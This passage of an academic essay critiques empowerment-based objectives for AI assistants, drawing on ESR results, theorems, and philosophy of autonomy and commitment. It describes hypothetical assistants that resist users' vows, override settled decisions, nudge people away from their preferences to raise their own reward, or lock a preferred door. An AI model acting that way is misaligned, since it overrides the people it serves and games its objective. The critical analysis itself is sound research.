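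This deference fails when a person needs help. Suppose a man wants to burn his old diaries. If he can light the fire himself, the diaries will burn whatever the robot does, so the robot incurs almost no penalty for handing him the matches. If his hands shake too badly to strike a match, the diaries survive unless the robot acts, so burning them for him counts as damage the robot caused. In a model with two states, burnt and unburnt, the penalty for burning them is 0.5 times the weight. The man's decision is the same in both cases, but the penalty discourages the robot from helping him carry it out when he depends on that help.

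The designers did allow for necessary damage. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of breaking eggs to make an omelette. They set the weight on the penalty so that the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty for the eggs, but the small gain from walking through a vase does not exceed the penalty for breaking it. The man could likewise have the diaries burned if that were the robot's task and the reward were large enough. His decision would then count because somebody had entered it as a task and assigned it a reward. The penalty for lost options would still count against burning the diaries.

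Some resistance is reasonable, since the robot may have misheard him or he may have pointed at the wrong box. Turner and colleagues designed their penalty for this kind of error, so that people could still correct a robot that had the wrong goal. A robot that asks "these ones?" before lighting the fire serves the man well. But the penalty depends only on what becomes unreachable, so his answer doesn't change it.

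## Having a child or taking a vow: choices that close off other choices

Having a child leaves a family with far fewer places to travel to, but nobody wants an assistant that obstructs families who want children. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives this example as a warning about its own method, which trains an assistant to raise a person's effective empowerment. The paper considers such conflicts, where one goal limits a person's capacity to pursue others, perhaps the main risk of maximising empowerment.

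The conflict comes from the objective, which adds up the influence of the person's actions now and at every later step, counting later steps a little less. Suppose a couple are equally likely to choose any of sixteen holiday destinations each year, but could manage only four with a small child. Their choice contributes 4 bits a year without the child and 2 bits with one. Before discounting, the assistant's total therefore falls by 2 bits for every year the child is small, however much the couple want the child.

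The paper's theorem linking empowerment to people's rewards does not help here. It assumes that possible rewards are spread evenly and that the person could eventually reach every state in the model from where they start. Parents can't return to a state in which they never had a child, so the second assumption fails for them in any model that includes such states.

A defender of empowerment may reply that a child also gives parents new things to do. They can teach her to swim or bring her up in two languages, and a model that recorded every way her life might go under their influence would give them far more bits than any list of holidays. But an assistant using that model would have a reason to press reluctant couples to have children. In both cases, the assistant's aim depends on what the modeller chose to record, not on what the couple want. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell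 accepts something close to the first result. He writes that an AI that empowers a few specific people may seek to end reproduction, although this tendency breaks down as the group widens towards humanity in general.

In the discussion of that essay, Stephen Zhao gives two smaller cases. Tourists go deep into the ocean in a submarine, where they can do almost nothing for some hours, and environmentalists have themselves tied to a tree in protest. He argues that people sometimes want to commit to a decision and its consequences even if this reduces their empowerment. Cannell answers that the tourists convert money into knowledge and a good story. But as with the expensive meal eaten alone, this hardly explains the choice of someone who just wants to look at the seabed.

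Suppose loggers will fell a tree unless a protester ties herself to it. Before she decides, she can bring about a standing tree or a felled one, so she has 1 bit of empowerment. Once she is tied to it, the tree stands whatever she does, so she has 0 bits. She has given up her influence to save something she cared about. An assistant that arrived afterwards and tried to restore her empowerment would untie her.

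Another commenter imagines someone who decides to die after five hundred years of climbing mountains, proving theorems and skiing on the moons of Saturn. Cannell concedes that an AI concerned only with that person's empowerment would never want them to give up, and counts this in favour of empowerment. He describes Bob, who is happy until a cosmic ray causes a brain tumour that makes him suicidal. Before the tumour, Bob would have wanted someone to stop him from killing himself if this happened. Cannell thinks nearly everyone who wants to die would rather end their suffering some other way if they could.

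The argument is strong for Bob and for people in a suicidal crisis, whom others have good reason to protect. It is much weaker for someone whose decision isn't a symptom of anything, or for a dying patient who refuses another round of treatment. Empowerment doesn't distinguish between these cases, because death scores zero however a person comes to it. The commenter adds that the problem extends beyond death, since an assistant that resists a fall to zero will also resist smaller falls in empowerment.

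### The monk and the prisoner

A monk lives in a small cell and never leaves the monastery. He took his vows twenty years ago after long thought, knowing that the order keeps its gate locked, and he would take them again. A prisoner lives in an identical cell, on an identical timetable, because a court sent him there. Each evening, either man can read, pray, sleep or sweep the floor. If these are the only outcomes either can bring about, each has log2 4 = 2 bits of empowerment.

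Most accounts of autonomy treat the monk as far more autonomous than the prisoner, because the monk chose his life and endorses it, while the prisoner neither chose nor endorses his. Empowerment ignores how people came to be in their situations and gives both men the same score.

The obvious repair is to add the past to the state, so that the model records that one man took vows and a court sentenced the other. Write L for this record and X′ for everything else about the later state. Then

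I(A; X′, L) = I(A; X′) + I(A; L | X′) = I(A; X′) + 0.

The last term is zero because nothing a man does tonight can alter what happened twenty years ago. The monk and the prisoner can each still reach four futures, which gives each of them 2 bits, even though the monk took vows in all of his futures and a court sentenced the prisoner in all of his. The formula measures only how much a person's actions can affect which future occurs, so a fact common to all the futures he can reach adds nothing.

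A more careful modeller might let the past change what later actions count as. If the order leaves its gate open, a monk who walks out breaks a vow, while a guest on a week's retreat merely goes home early. But both can either stay or leave, so both have 1 bit. The number of outcomes doesn't reflect how serious the monk's choice is. His score matches the prisoner's if the gate is locked and the guest's if it is open, with or without the vow.

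If an assistant guided by empowerment could get either the monastery's or the prison's locked gate opened, it would have no reason to start with the prison. Opening the monastery's gate would harm a monk who joined that order because its gate was locked, even though he could still stay.

### Being able to bind oneself

A better defence of empowerment is that being able to take a vow is itself an option, so a person who can't bind themselves has less influence over the future than one who can. On this argument, an assistant that maximised empowerment should support vows, contracts and marriages.

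In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling points out that the law gives companies the right to be sued as well as the right to sue. Nobody wants to be sued, but a company that nobody could sue would find it hard to make a promise that others trusted. Likewise, a borrower who cannot bind himself to repay gets no loan. In both cases, giving up one option brings more options in return, and a good model would count that gain.

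A vow like the monk's is different because it narrows his life and gives him nothing to trade for. Suppose a woman has eight ordinary options today, each leading to a different state, and will have eight again in the next period. Her score over the two periods is 3 + 3 = 6 bits. An assistant could also open a ninth option, a binding one, which leaves her only one thing to do in the next period. Opening it raises today's score to log2 9 ≈ 3.17 bits. If she uses it, the next period's score falls from 3 bits to 0. If the assistant expects her to use it with probability p, then

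score with the binding option = 3.17 + 3 × (1 − p).

This is more than 6 only if p is below 0.17 ÷ 3, or about 5.7%.

So the assistant allows her to take a vow only if she almost certainly won't. It will give the convent's address to someone who merely likes to know that the convent exists, but not to someone who has wanted to enter it since she was sixteen, because it is nearly sure that she would go. Even a woman who picked one of the nine options at random, which gives today's 3.17 bits, would choose the vow 11% of the time, which is too often for the assistant to allow it.

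The limit depends on how much the choice closes off and for how long. The table gives the highest chance of use at which the assistant would still make the binding option available, assuming it can do so only today.

| Options left after binding, out of eight | Binding lasts one later period | Binding lasts ten later periods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7% | 0.57% |
| 4 | 17% | 1.7% |
| 6 | 41% | 4.1% |
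| 7 | 88% | 8.8% |

Short, mild commitments pass easily, but long ones fail even if they remove only one option in eight. Most commitments that shape a life, such as marriage or training for a narrow trade, are long.

A defender could object that this result comes from adding up separate periods. Counting whole histories, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues did with the board of switches, avoids that problem. Without the binding option, the woman has 8 × 8 = 64 possible histories. With it she has 65, so her score rises from 6 bits to about 6.02, however likely she is to take the vow. This is the best version of the reply because it removes the assistant's reason to refuse her.

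Two difficulties remain. First, opening a ninth ordinary option would give her 72 histories, or 6.17 bits, so an assistant with time for only one job would still choose that over the convent. Second, although 65 histories is the right count at the start, an assistant that recalculates in the next period, after the vow, will find that she has 0 bits and will look for ways to get her out. It can leave her vow alone only if it sticks to the calculation it made before she took it, and the formula gives it no reason to do that.

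### Why philosophers value binding

Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, borrows an example from Jean-Paul Sartre. A young man must either stay with his mother or leave for England to fight with the Free French. He values both, and neither outweighs the other. He decides to stay, then changes his mind and decides to go. Each decision rests on something he values, so he governs himself at each moment. But Bratman argues that the man's self-governance over time is weaker than if he had kept to his first decision, because he has dropped the plan that would have unified his conduct.

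Bratman allows people to revise their plans. A law student who moves from criminal law to tort law has kept her larger plan of earning a law degree, and if she has learned something that gives her conclusive reason to switch, refusing would be stubborn. The young man doesn't need anyone to remove his option of going to England, either. An assistant can leave that option available and still respect his decision, provided it doesn't keep raising the subject. His example therefore supports leaving some options unused, which is a weaker claim than saying that people should be able to eliminate them.

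The usual example of destroying an option is Ulysses. Schelling's *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command* (1980) opens with the passage from the *Odyssey* about the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths. To hear it safely, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) made this the model of precommitment, in which a person who expects to act irrationally later takes steps now to prevent it. Elster argues that Ulysses is not perfectly rational, but knows this and deals with it rationally.

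Defenders of empowerment can argue that the measure supports Ulysses's choice to be tied to the mast, because losing options now prevents a larger loss later. He has no options while the song lasts, but without the ropes he would have drowned, so his empowerment is higher with them over any horizon longer than the song. The same reasoning applies to someone who locks away a drug that would otherwise take over their life.

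Schelling (1982), *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, also includes cases with much less at stake. In one, he asks for a hotel room without a television because he knows he would watch the late film, and he would even pay extra to have the set disconnected. An assistant that booked hotels to maximise his empowerment would choose the room with the television and not pay to disconnect it. He may simply not want to be someone who stays up for bad films, even if a good night's sleep would arguably also give him more options the next day.

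Schelling contrasts this with the normal case, in which a person books a skiing holiday months ahead and wants their later preferences to decide what they do there. In the hotel he wants the opposite, and would "now prefer to frustrate my later preferences". We can't tell which situation he is in by counting the options in each.

Software designers face the same problem. *SwitchTube* (2026) presents a tool for limiting one's own use of apps and describes a common design in which the user sets a goal and the program enforces it. Designers must decide how strict to make the limit, since one that is too easy to override may not work. An assistant that raised the user's empowerment at every step would usually make the limit as easy to override as possible, which suits people who don't want a limit.

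Bratman thinks Ulysses manages himself but does not govern himself, because the ropes block his self-government while the Sirens sing. On this view, a monk who chooses each day to stay behind an open gate governs himself better than one who relies on a lock. Philosophers disagree about how far binding oneself counts as autonomy, but even if Bratman is right, the crew would not necessarily have respected Ulysses by untying him.

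Gerald Dworkin's objection is more general. In *Is more choice better than less?* (1982, online 2012), he argues that an extra option can sometimes hurt. Pomona College's *Dworkin on Choice* summarises the attractive argument for the opposite view. If you don't want the new option, you can ignore it and be no worse off, and if you do want it, you are better off. Kreps likewise assumed that adding items never makes a menu worse.

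One of Dworkin's cases, which Pomona College discusses at length, is prenatal testing. Once doctors could detect conditions such as Down's syndrome before birth and the law allowed parents to end the pregnancy, having a child with such a condition became much more of a choice. Dworkin worries that people who could have chosen otherwise become answerable for the outcome and come under pressure to choose what others think responsible. Parents who would have welcomed the child in any case can't ignore the new option, because even declining it is now a decision they may have to defend.

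A good model would capture some harms from extra options. In David Velleman's 1992 article "Against the Right to Die", a night cashier is better off without the ability to open the safe, because a robber has nothing to gain by threatening him. An assistant that predicted the robbery would also predict that the ability endangers all his other options. The parents' new option, by contrast, need not reduce what they can do later. It changes only what having the child means to them and to others, and the score would leave that out however long the horizon.

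### What speaks for keeping options open

John Stuart Mill defended people's freedom to run their own lives, but in *On Liberty* (1859) he approves of laws that void contracts in which people sell themselves into slavery. A man who sells himself uses his liberty once to give up all later use of it, and Mill says that the principle of freedom cannot require him to be "free not to be free". An assistant that maximised empowerment would also reject such a contract, for a similar reason, because that one choice would rule out every later one.

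Mill's rule stops the law from enforcing a contract to become a slave, but a man may still serve another person every day if he goes on wanting to. An assistant could treat vows the same way, by helping a person make one and refusing to help anyone hold them to it by force. A monk would then be free to leave and would keep his vow by his own choice, as Bratman also recommends in his account of self-government.

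Mill was more careful about marriage. He thought people should have some freedom to withdraw from all but a few personal engagements, but he rejected Wilhelm von Humboldt's proposal that either spouse could end a marriage just by declaring a wish to. Each spouse has led the other to build a life on the promise, and they may have children. Empowerment gives these obligations no weight, either when it counts against marrying or when it later counts in favour of an easy way out.

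The law is also reluctant to help people bind themselves. A review of Schelling's work in Partisan Review (1984) gives his examples: nobody can have himself locked up on a "fat farm" against his later will, or make a binding agreement that others will kill him if his mind or body deteriorates, even if he then pleads to live. Few people would want the second agreement to be enforceable. Schelling also cautions anyone inclined to side with the earlier self. He thinks it right to pull a man out of bed when his alarm goes off, but admits he is not impartial, because he writes only when awake and the self that might prefer to stay in bed has no say.

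The case for keeping options open is strongest for children. Joel Feinberg's essay "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980) argues that others hold some rights in trust for a child until the child is old enough to use them. Feinberg discusses Amish parents in the United States who wanted to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, leaving them with an education that prepares a child for Amish life and little else. Because nobody yet knows what the child will want as an adult, Kreps's argument for flexibility works best here, and empowerment might be quite a good guide, as long as the options it counted were worth having.

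A child's options are held in trust for her only until she grows up. An open future is valuable to a young woman partly because she will choose among its options herself, for example by becoming a surgeon and giving up farming. An assistant that still protected all her options when she was forty would be treating her as if she held them in trust for herself and were not free to give them up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes autonomy as a barrier to unchecked paternalism, which adults have and young children lack.

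Adults can also lose an open future without deciding anything. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that an AI system can be accurate and fair and still make the choices that form a person's values look already settled. A student whose software keeps ranking nursing first may become a nurse without seriously considering anything else. The paper argues that systems should keep such choices open and revisable. This is a good demand to make of the software, which should not settle the question for the student. If it also meant that a nurse of twenty years should keep her career under review, it would conflict with Bratman's view.

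Some philosophers would also treat the monk more like the prisoner. Marina Oshana argues that control over one's motives is not enough for control over one's life, and that autonomy depends on a person's social circumstances. On her account, a monk behind a locked gate may lack autonomy however sincerely he endorses his vows. A low empowerment score would then be correct. But Oshana also allows that other things can sometimes matter more than autonomy, so she need not think anyone should have stopped him from entering the monastery.

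Derek Parfit's Russian nobleman is a harder case than any of these. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia knows that he will inherit large estates in several years. He plans to give the land to the peasants but fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. Then he makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to, and tells her to regard the man who asks as no longer him. In middle age, he asks her to revoke the document.

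Parfit thinks the wife could naturally feel that she made her promise to the young man, and that the older one can't release her from it. Others will say that the older man is also running his own life, and that people are entitled to outgrow the ideals they had at twenty-five. An assistant that maximizes the man's empowerment would side with his older self, because keeping the estates adds many bits to his score and the peasants' gains don't count toward it. His change of mind plays no part in this, since the assistant would also try to stop him if he had kept his ideals and were about to sign the land away.

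### Before and after a decision

These cases divide fairly well according to who closes the option and whether the person has decided. Keeping options open respects people who are undecided and protects them from others who would decide for them, whether parents, employers or software. A couple unsure about having a child should be free to remain unsure, and an assistant serves them well if it tells them about the holidays they would lose along with everything else that would change. Once they have decided to have the child, an assistant that still counts the lost holidays against it is overruling them, when it should help them prepare.

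The hard cases arise when a person makes a decision and later wants to reverse it. It is usually better to follow Mill and let people reverse decisions that mainly concern themselves. Ulysses, and people who ask a friend to keep their car keys for the evening, are exceptions because their change of mind is brief, they predicted it and they asked for help resisting it. The nobleman also predicted his change of mind, but it lasted for the rest of his life, and reasonable people will disagree about what his wife should do. When a step is irreversible, others are also justified in checking that the person means it, which usually takes a question or two.

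To draw these distinctions, an assistant would need to know whether a person had made a decision, which is information about their goals. Zhao considers an assistant with one mode that empowers people, another that infers their goals and helps achieve them, and a component that detects when someone means to commit to a course of action. Zhao doubts that this would work. Detecting commitment requires the assistant to infer people's intentions, and the main attraction of empowerment was that it didn't require this.

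## People with settled wills: measuring influence from actual behaviour

Effective empowerment takes some account of what people have decided, because it depends on what they do and not on everything they could do. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses it to train an assistant called Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR). Using effective empowerment avoids some of the earlier failures. In the hub, for example, the assistant would unlock the doors, because people who want to get into a room have no reason to touch the useless switches. But people who know what they want often do the same thing every time, which makes their effective empowerment zero.

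### Two ways to be in control of a hill

Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, illustrate the difference between the two measures with a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. An agent that maximises empowerment in the original sense, which they call potential empowerment, climbs to the top and stays there, because every path down starts from that point. An agent that maximises effective empowerment goes down, taking different paths on different occasions.

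ESR applies the second idea to a person who acts alongside an assistant. Write Aₜ for the person's action at step t and S⁺ for a later state. The delay before S⁺ is random, and its typical length depends on the discount γ. At a discount of 0.9 it averages about ten steps. Then

effective empowerment = I(A₀; S⁺) + γ I(A₁; S⁺) + γ² I(A₂; S⁺) + …

Each term is the mutual information given the state at that step, with probabilities taken from how the person and the assistant actually behave. The formula has no maximum because the designers can record how a person acts but not how the same person would act under every other policy. They also think leaving out the maximum makes the assistant more helpful, because the assistant then works on the states people want to reach instead of on all states.

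### Matching actions to futures

Calculating these terms directly would require the probability of every later state, which is infeasible in all but toy environments. ESR instead estimates them by contrastive learning. It takes a batch of recorded moments, each paired with a state that followed it some steps later, shuffles the later states, and trains a neural network to match them up again.

The network does this twice. In one version its clues are the state at that moment, the assistant's action and the person's action. In the other it has to manage without the person's action. If the person's action makes the right future easier to pick out, that action influenced the future. With enough training, the difference between the network's two scores approaches, up to a constant,

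log [P(later state | state, person's action) ÷ P(later state | state)],

and the average of this quantity is the mutual information. The assistant receives the difference as its reward and learns by trial and error to earn as much of it as possible.

On the grid of heavy blocks that Du and colleagues designed, ESR did about as well as their AvE with two blocks. With five or more, ESR did much better, and AvE did worse than an assistant that moved at random. A version of ESR that considered only the immediate reward did far worse than the standard one.

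The larger test used Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. One cook prepares dishes, and the other, the assistant, passes ingredients and plates. The table gives the average score with each kind of assistant on three kitchen layouts.

| Layout | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
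| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

ESR came first on every layout, beating the random assistant by between 21% and 40%. This comparison is more informative than those with the other methods, because reward inference did no better than random on two of the three layouts and AvE did worse than random on all three. So the results show that ESR helps, but they are weak evidence that it beats a good method of inferring what someone wants.

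In Coordination Ring, the assistant learned to wait until the other cook had put an onion in a pot and then add one to the same pot, even though another pot was nearly full. It followed the other cook's lead without a model of that cook's goal, which the approach is meant to make possible.

However, the other cook was a program trained to imitate human play. The designers say that they did not test ESR with real people, who might behave differently. A program that learns from the pooled play of many people mixes their habits, so it is probably less predictable than any one of those people.

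### A floor under average reward

The theorem in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* connects this objective to what people want. It assumes that the person has some reward in mind and chooses better actions more often than worse ones. A number β says how reliably. At β = 0 the person acts at random, and at a high β they nearly always take the best action. The theorem states that, over a long enough horizon,

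√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β ÷ e) × average reward,

where e is about 2.718 and the average runs over all the rewards the person might have in mind. It needs two further assumptions. Any way of dividing a fixed amount of reward among the states must be as likely as any other, and the person must be able to get to every state eventually, as the couple who have a child can't.

Read from right to left, this guarantees that average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least e ÷ β times the square root of effective empowerment. If effective empowerment is 1 (in the natural units of the theorem, or about 1.44 bits), the guaranteed minimum is 0.27 when β is 10 and 0.027 when β is 100. For a given score, the theorem therefore guarantees less to people with a higher β, who are better at getting what they want. It also allows someone with an effective empowerment of zero to get everything they ever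 wanted, because their guaranteed minimum is zero.

The designers mention that the argument can be adapted to other assumptions about rewards by adding a correction that favours the states people are more likely to want. To apply the correction, a designer would have to know which states those are.

Ji and colleagues, three of whom helped prove the original theorem, have since examined how much depends on treating all states alike. On that assumption, they prove a similar result for worlds with a finite number of states. If an agent first learns a set of behaviours, then finds out its reward and picks the best behaviour, the average reward it can get is at least about half the information, in natural units, that the choice of behaviour carries about the later state. They also prove that without the assumption, the information can be arbitrarily large while the benefit is arbitrarily close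 to zero.

This also happens where states vary continuously. A dial might have a thousand settings, each warming a room by a thousandth of a degree more than the last, and a thermometer might be precise enough to tell them apart. Choosing a setting at random would then send almost 10 bits to the thermometer, but the person in the room would be equally comfortable at every setting.

### Habits and coin tosses

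Suppose a hiker at the top of the hill has two paths down, each leading to its own village. Mutual information is the same whichever way round one calculates it, so

I(A; S⁺) = H(A) − H(A | S⁺) ≤ H(A).

The influence of an action can't exceed the entropy of the action itself, which is how unpredictable it is. If the hiker tosses a coin at the top, her choice carries 1 bit. If she takes the left path 99 times in 100, it carries about 0.08 bits, and if she always takes it, nothing. (*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* builds a writing rule for AI assistants on the same bound.)

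Her empowerment in the original sense is 1 bit in all three cases. If she takes the left path because her mother lives at the bottom of it, a low score based on her actual behaviour reflects how much the choice matters to her.

ESR's reward shows how this could mislead an assistant. When the hiker goes left as usual, learning her action raises the probability of the left-hand village from 0.99 to 1, for a reward of 0.01 bits. When she goes right, it raises the probability of the other village from 0.01 to 1, for a reward of 6.6 bits. The average reward is highest if she is equally likely to take either path. An assistant that could influence her would therefore increase its average reward by weakening her settled preference, for instance by mentioning the right-hand path each time they reached the top.

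An assistant could also raise a person's effective empowerment by closing off the only room they want. In the hall with eight doors, a person who always uses the fifth has an effective empowerment of zero. If the assistant locks that door and the person then tries the other seven at random, the score rises to log2 7, or about 2.81 bits.

The same problem affects the measure of harm to bystanders in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. A bystander who always takes the same route has no effective empowerment to lose, so by this measure an assistant that blocks the route does them no harm.

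A defender can object that unpredictability depends on who is predicting. Suppose eight people live off the hall, and each always goes to their own room. An observer who can't tell them apart is unsure which door the next one will use, so their actions carry 3 bits. Locking four of the doors would reduce this to 2 bits, because four residents would be stuck in the hall, so the assistant has a reason not to lock them. On this reading, effective empowerment rewards an assistant for serving people whose aims it does not know, even if each person's aims are settled.

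I think this is the right way to understand the theorem. Its proof depends on the fact that, over a long horizon, people's actions carry information about the future only through the reward they are pursuing, which the assistant doesn't know. But an assistant that lives with someone will learn their aims. Once it can tell the residents apart, each of them scores zero, and the assistant no longer has a reason to keep any of their doors open. To avoid this, a designer would have to prevent the assistant from learning who it is helping, even though we normally expect help to get better as the helper gets to know us.

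Ruiz-Serra and colleagues split the information in people's actions into goal revelation and random variation that the goal doesn't explain, such as exploration or mistakes. The random part is zero for people who reliably do what is best for their goal, and goal revelation is also zero if the goal is already known. Maximising this information takes randomness that a person with a goal tries to avoid, so pursuing a goal and maximising the information are "opposite activities".

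### "I can do no other"

When Martin Luther refused to take back his writings before the Diet of Worms in 1521, he is supposed to have said, "Here I stand; I can do no other." Harry Frankfurt made the remark a central example in his essay "The Importance of What We Care About". As the passage quoted in *Volitional Necessity and Volitional Shift* explains, neither logic nor the laws of nature stopped Luther from recanting. He knew that in one sense he was able to do it, but he cared too much to go through with it. Frankfurt calls this kind of constraint volitional necessity.

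Effective empowerment doesn't distinguish between a person whose conduct is fixed by conviction and one whose conduct has no effect. Luther could either recant or refuse, so his empowerment was 1 bit, which corresponds to the sense in which he could have recanted. But if anyone who knew him could be sure he would refuse, his effective empowerment was zero. It would have risen to 1 bit if his judges had shaken his conviction until he was equally likely to recant or refuse. A man bound and gagged so that nothing he did could make a difference would also have scored zero.

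*Here I Stand. About the Weight of Personal Practical Necessity* observes that we don't regard Luther's inability to act otherwise as a deficit, and that it seems to give his decision more weight. Frankfurt goes further, holding that people need such limits. On his view, someone who could come to care about anything at all would have a will too empty to be autonomous.

Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, gives ordinary examples of the same thing. We can't start or stop loving someone just by deciding to, and parents don't reason their way to loving their children. He contrasts caring with an idle wish to flick away a crumb. A person may act on that wish freely, but would not mind losing it. People who care about something want to go on wanting it, and will try to revive the desire if it fades. Frankfurt thinks caring unifies a person over time in this way,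 much as plans do for Bratman.

A settled will makes people predictable about what matters most to them. A father who has two clean shirts and doesn't mind which he wears chooses at random, so his choice carries 1 bit. He always feeds his daughter, so that choice carries 0 bits. An assistant guided by effective empowerment would therefore put more weight on protecting his choice of shirt than his choice to feed her. Effective empowerment is calculated only from people's choices, but Marta Szabat quotes Frankfurt's claim that what people care about reveals more about their will than their decisions or choices do.

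*Norm-Guided Formation of Cares Without Volitional Necessity* argues that autonomy doesn't need volitional necessity, because people can form autonomous cares while retaining real leeway to care about other things. If that is correct, a Luther who truly couldn't have wavered lacked something that matters to autonomy. But leeway is a matter of what people could do, and someone can have it for a lifetime and use it the same way every time. This view therefore gives no more support than the one it rejects to a measure that rewards people for varying what they do.

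### Three addicts

Frankfurt's 1971 article compares three people with the same addiction. The unwilling addict takes the drug against his will. The willing addict is glad to want the drug and, according to *Frankfurt's Theory*, would do whatever was necessary to get his craving back if it faded. The wanton addict may feel a conflict between wanting the drug and wanting to stop, but he doesn't care which desire wins. Only the willing and unwilling addicts have second-order volitions.

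If all three take the drug every evening, their effective empowerment with respect to that choice is zero, and nothing in their behaviour separates them. The original measure doesn't distinguish them either, because their addiction is the same. Each has 1 bit if the modeller counts refusing the drug as something an addict can do, and 0 bits if the modeller decides that the addiction rules it out.

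The willing and unwilling addicts need very different things from an assistant. It could help the unwilling addict keep the drug out of the house, but doing this to the willing one would require careful thought. Endorsement is the only one of the four conditions that differs between them, and it does not affect either score.

Effective empowerment also tracks the unwilling addict's recovery poorly. It is zero while he gives in every evening and 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two outcomes, when he resists half the time. As he gets better at resisting, it falls to 0.29 bits when he resists 19 evenings in 20 and to zero when he has stopped for good. He governs himself best at that point, but his score is the same as when he gave in every evening.

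A man free of his addiction has better health, more money and more to do in the evenings. Effective empowerment includes later steps, so these gains could easily outweigh the missing bit and give an assistant a reason to support his recovery. But they would give it an equal reason to cure the willing addict against his will, and it would still take no account of what either man thinks of his desires.

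### Ann, Beth and the dean

Brainwashing can also produce endorsement, as Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) illustrates with two philosophers. Ann works extraordinarily hard and has chosen that life. Beth is just as gifted but more easy-going, and values other things besides philosophy. Their dean, who wants more output from Beth, hires brainwashers who give her Ann's values overnight. Beth wakes up devoted to her work and, on reflection, thoroughly approves. Mele argues that Ann holds these values autonomously but Beth doesn't, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacity to control what she values.

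John Christman proposes a test that would explain the difference in "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991). On this test, a desire is a person's own only if they didn't resist its development and wouldn't have resisted if they had paid attention to how it was developing. Nothing may block them from reflecting on the desire, and that reflection must be free of self-deception. Beth would presumably have objected to the dean's plan. Most people wouldn't object to learning from their parents to love music, so that love can be their own.

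Frankfurt rejects this approach. Aristotle thought that people are responsible for their characters because they helped to form them. Frankfurt answers that this responsibility depends on our present effort to manage ourselves, and "not the story of how we came to be" as we are. On his view, even blind chance could produce a person whose desires are in harmony, and that person's will would be free. Scanlon points out that a desire might belong to someone because of its role in their life or its relation to their other desires, and not because they freely adopted it. Either view allows desires that come from love and upbringing, which nobody chooses, to be a person's own. Both views are harder to accept in Beth's case, because an account of autonomy that requires independence from manipulation should treat a dean pursuing his own ends differently from blind chance.

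Suppose Beth used to divide her evenings equally between writing, friends, music and her garden, and now always writes. Her empowerment is 2 bits both before and after, because she could still do any of the four. Her effective empowerment falls from 2 bits to zero. This counts in favour of effective empowerment as a measure, because an assistant trained on it would have had a reason to stop the dean.

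But it would have had this reason only because the brainwashing narrowed her evenings. If a different dean found Ann too intense and had the brainwashers give her Beth's old values, Ann's effective empowerment would rise from zero to 2 bits, and the assistant would have a reason to help the brainwashers. The two interventions wrong their victims in the same way. Recording the brainwashing in the state wouldn't fix this, for the same reason that recording the monk's vow added nothing to his score.

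The disagreement between Frankfurt and his critics doesn't need settling here, because neither measure includes the facts that either side would use to judge Beth's case. Frankfurt would have to know what she now thinks of her desires, and Mele and Christman would have to know how she acquired them.

### Measuring the road and not the driver

The best defence of empowerment is that it describes people's circumstances and was never meant to describe their wills. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that empowerment depends on the state, the available actions and how the environment responds, not on anyone's policy. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes potential empowerment, which measures how good a state is, from effective empowerment, which measures how good a set of policies is from that state.

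This is a strong reply to the examples of the three addicts and Luther. We don't complain that a map of footpaths fails to show where people want to walk. An assistant may also do better not to judge whether someone truly endorses a craving or a religious conviction, since it would need intimate knowledge of that person and would often get it wrong. One way to respect self-government is to remove obstacles and let people choose for themselves.

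But if empowerment describes only circumstances, as this defence holds, then equal scores are no evidence that two people are equally self-governing, and a rising score can't show that an assistant has preserved someone's autonomy, as Du and colleagues claim theirs does. At most, it could show that the person's opportunities have grown, and these may not be worth having, as in the case of the woman on the island.

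This defence doesn't work for effective empowerment, because that measure depends on how people behave. It represents the will only as a degree of unpredictability. Its supporters could reply that they use it to estimate the original measure, and *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* confirms that information computed from a policy is a lower bound on empowerment. But the estimate is least accurate for people with settled wills. For the hiker who nearly always takes the left path, it gives 0.08 bits when the true figure is 1. A designer who returned to the original measure to avoid this error would also bring back the problem of useless switches, which effective empowerment had solved.

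Leaving the will out of the measure is safest when the assistant can't affect the will. A robot that pushes blocks around a grid has little chance to alter what anyone cares about, so measuring circumstances covers most of the ways it could harm someone's autonomy. A program that talks to a person every day could gradually change what they care about, as the dean did to Beth overnight. As long as the person could still do everything they could do before, their empowerment would be unchanged, and an assistant that maximised it would have no reason to avoid changing them in this way.

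## A code assistant that stops at decision points

Programmers who use AI assistants often accept a long block of suggested code and then spend time fixing the one part that rests on a wrong guess. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, by Evan Ellis and colleagues, presents Empower, a method that trains an assistant to complete only predictable code and then hand control back. Effective empowerment gives predictable actions a low score, which made it a poor guide to autonomy in people with settled wills. Low scores for predictable actions make more sense for tedious code, since a person loses little if an assistant types what they were certain to type anyway.

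### Choosing where to stop

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give a probability for each token that could come next. Empower uses these probabilities to prepare its training examples. It starts from a finished program, picks a random point in it, and has a language model work out how likely the following text is, given the text so far. It then keeps the longest continuation whose improbability stays below a threshold η:

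length kept = the largest i for which −log2 P(next i tokens | text so far) < η.

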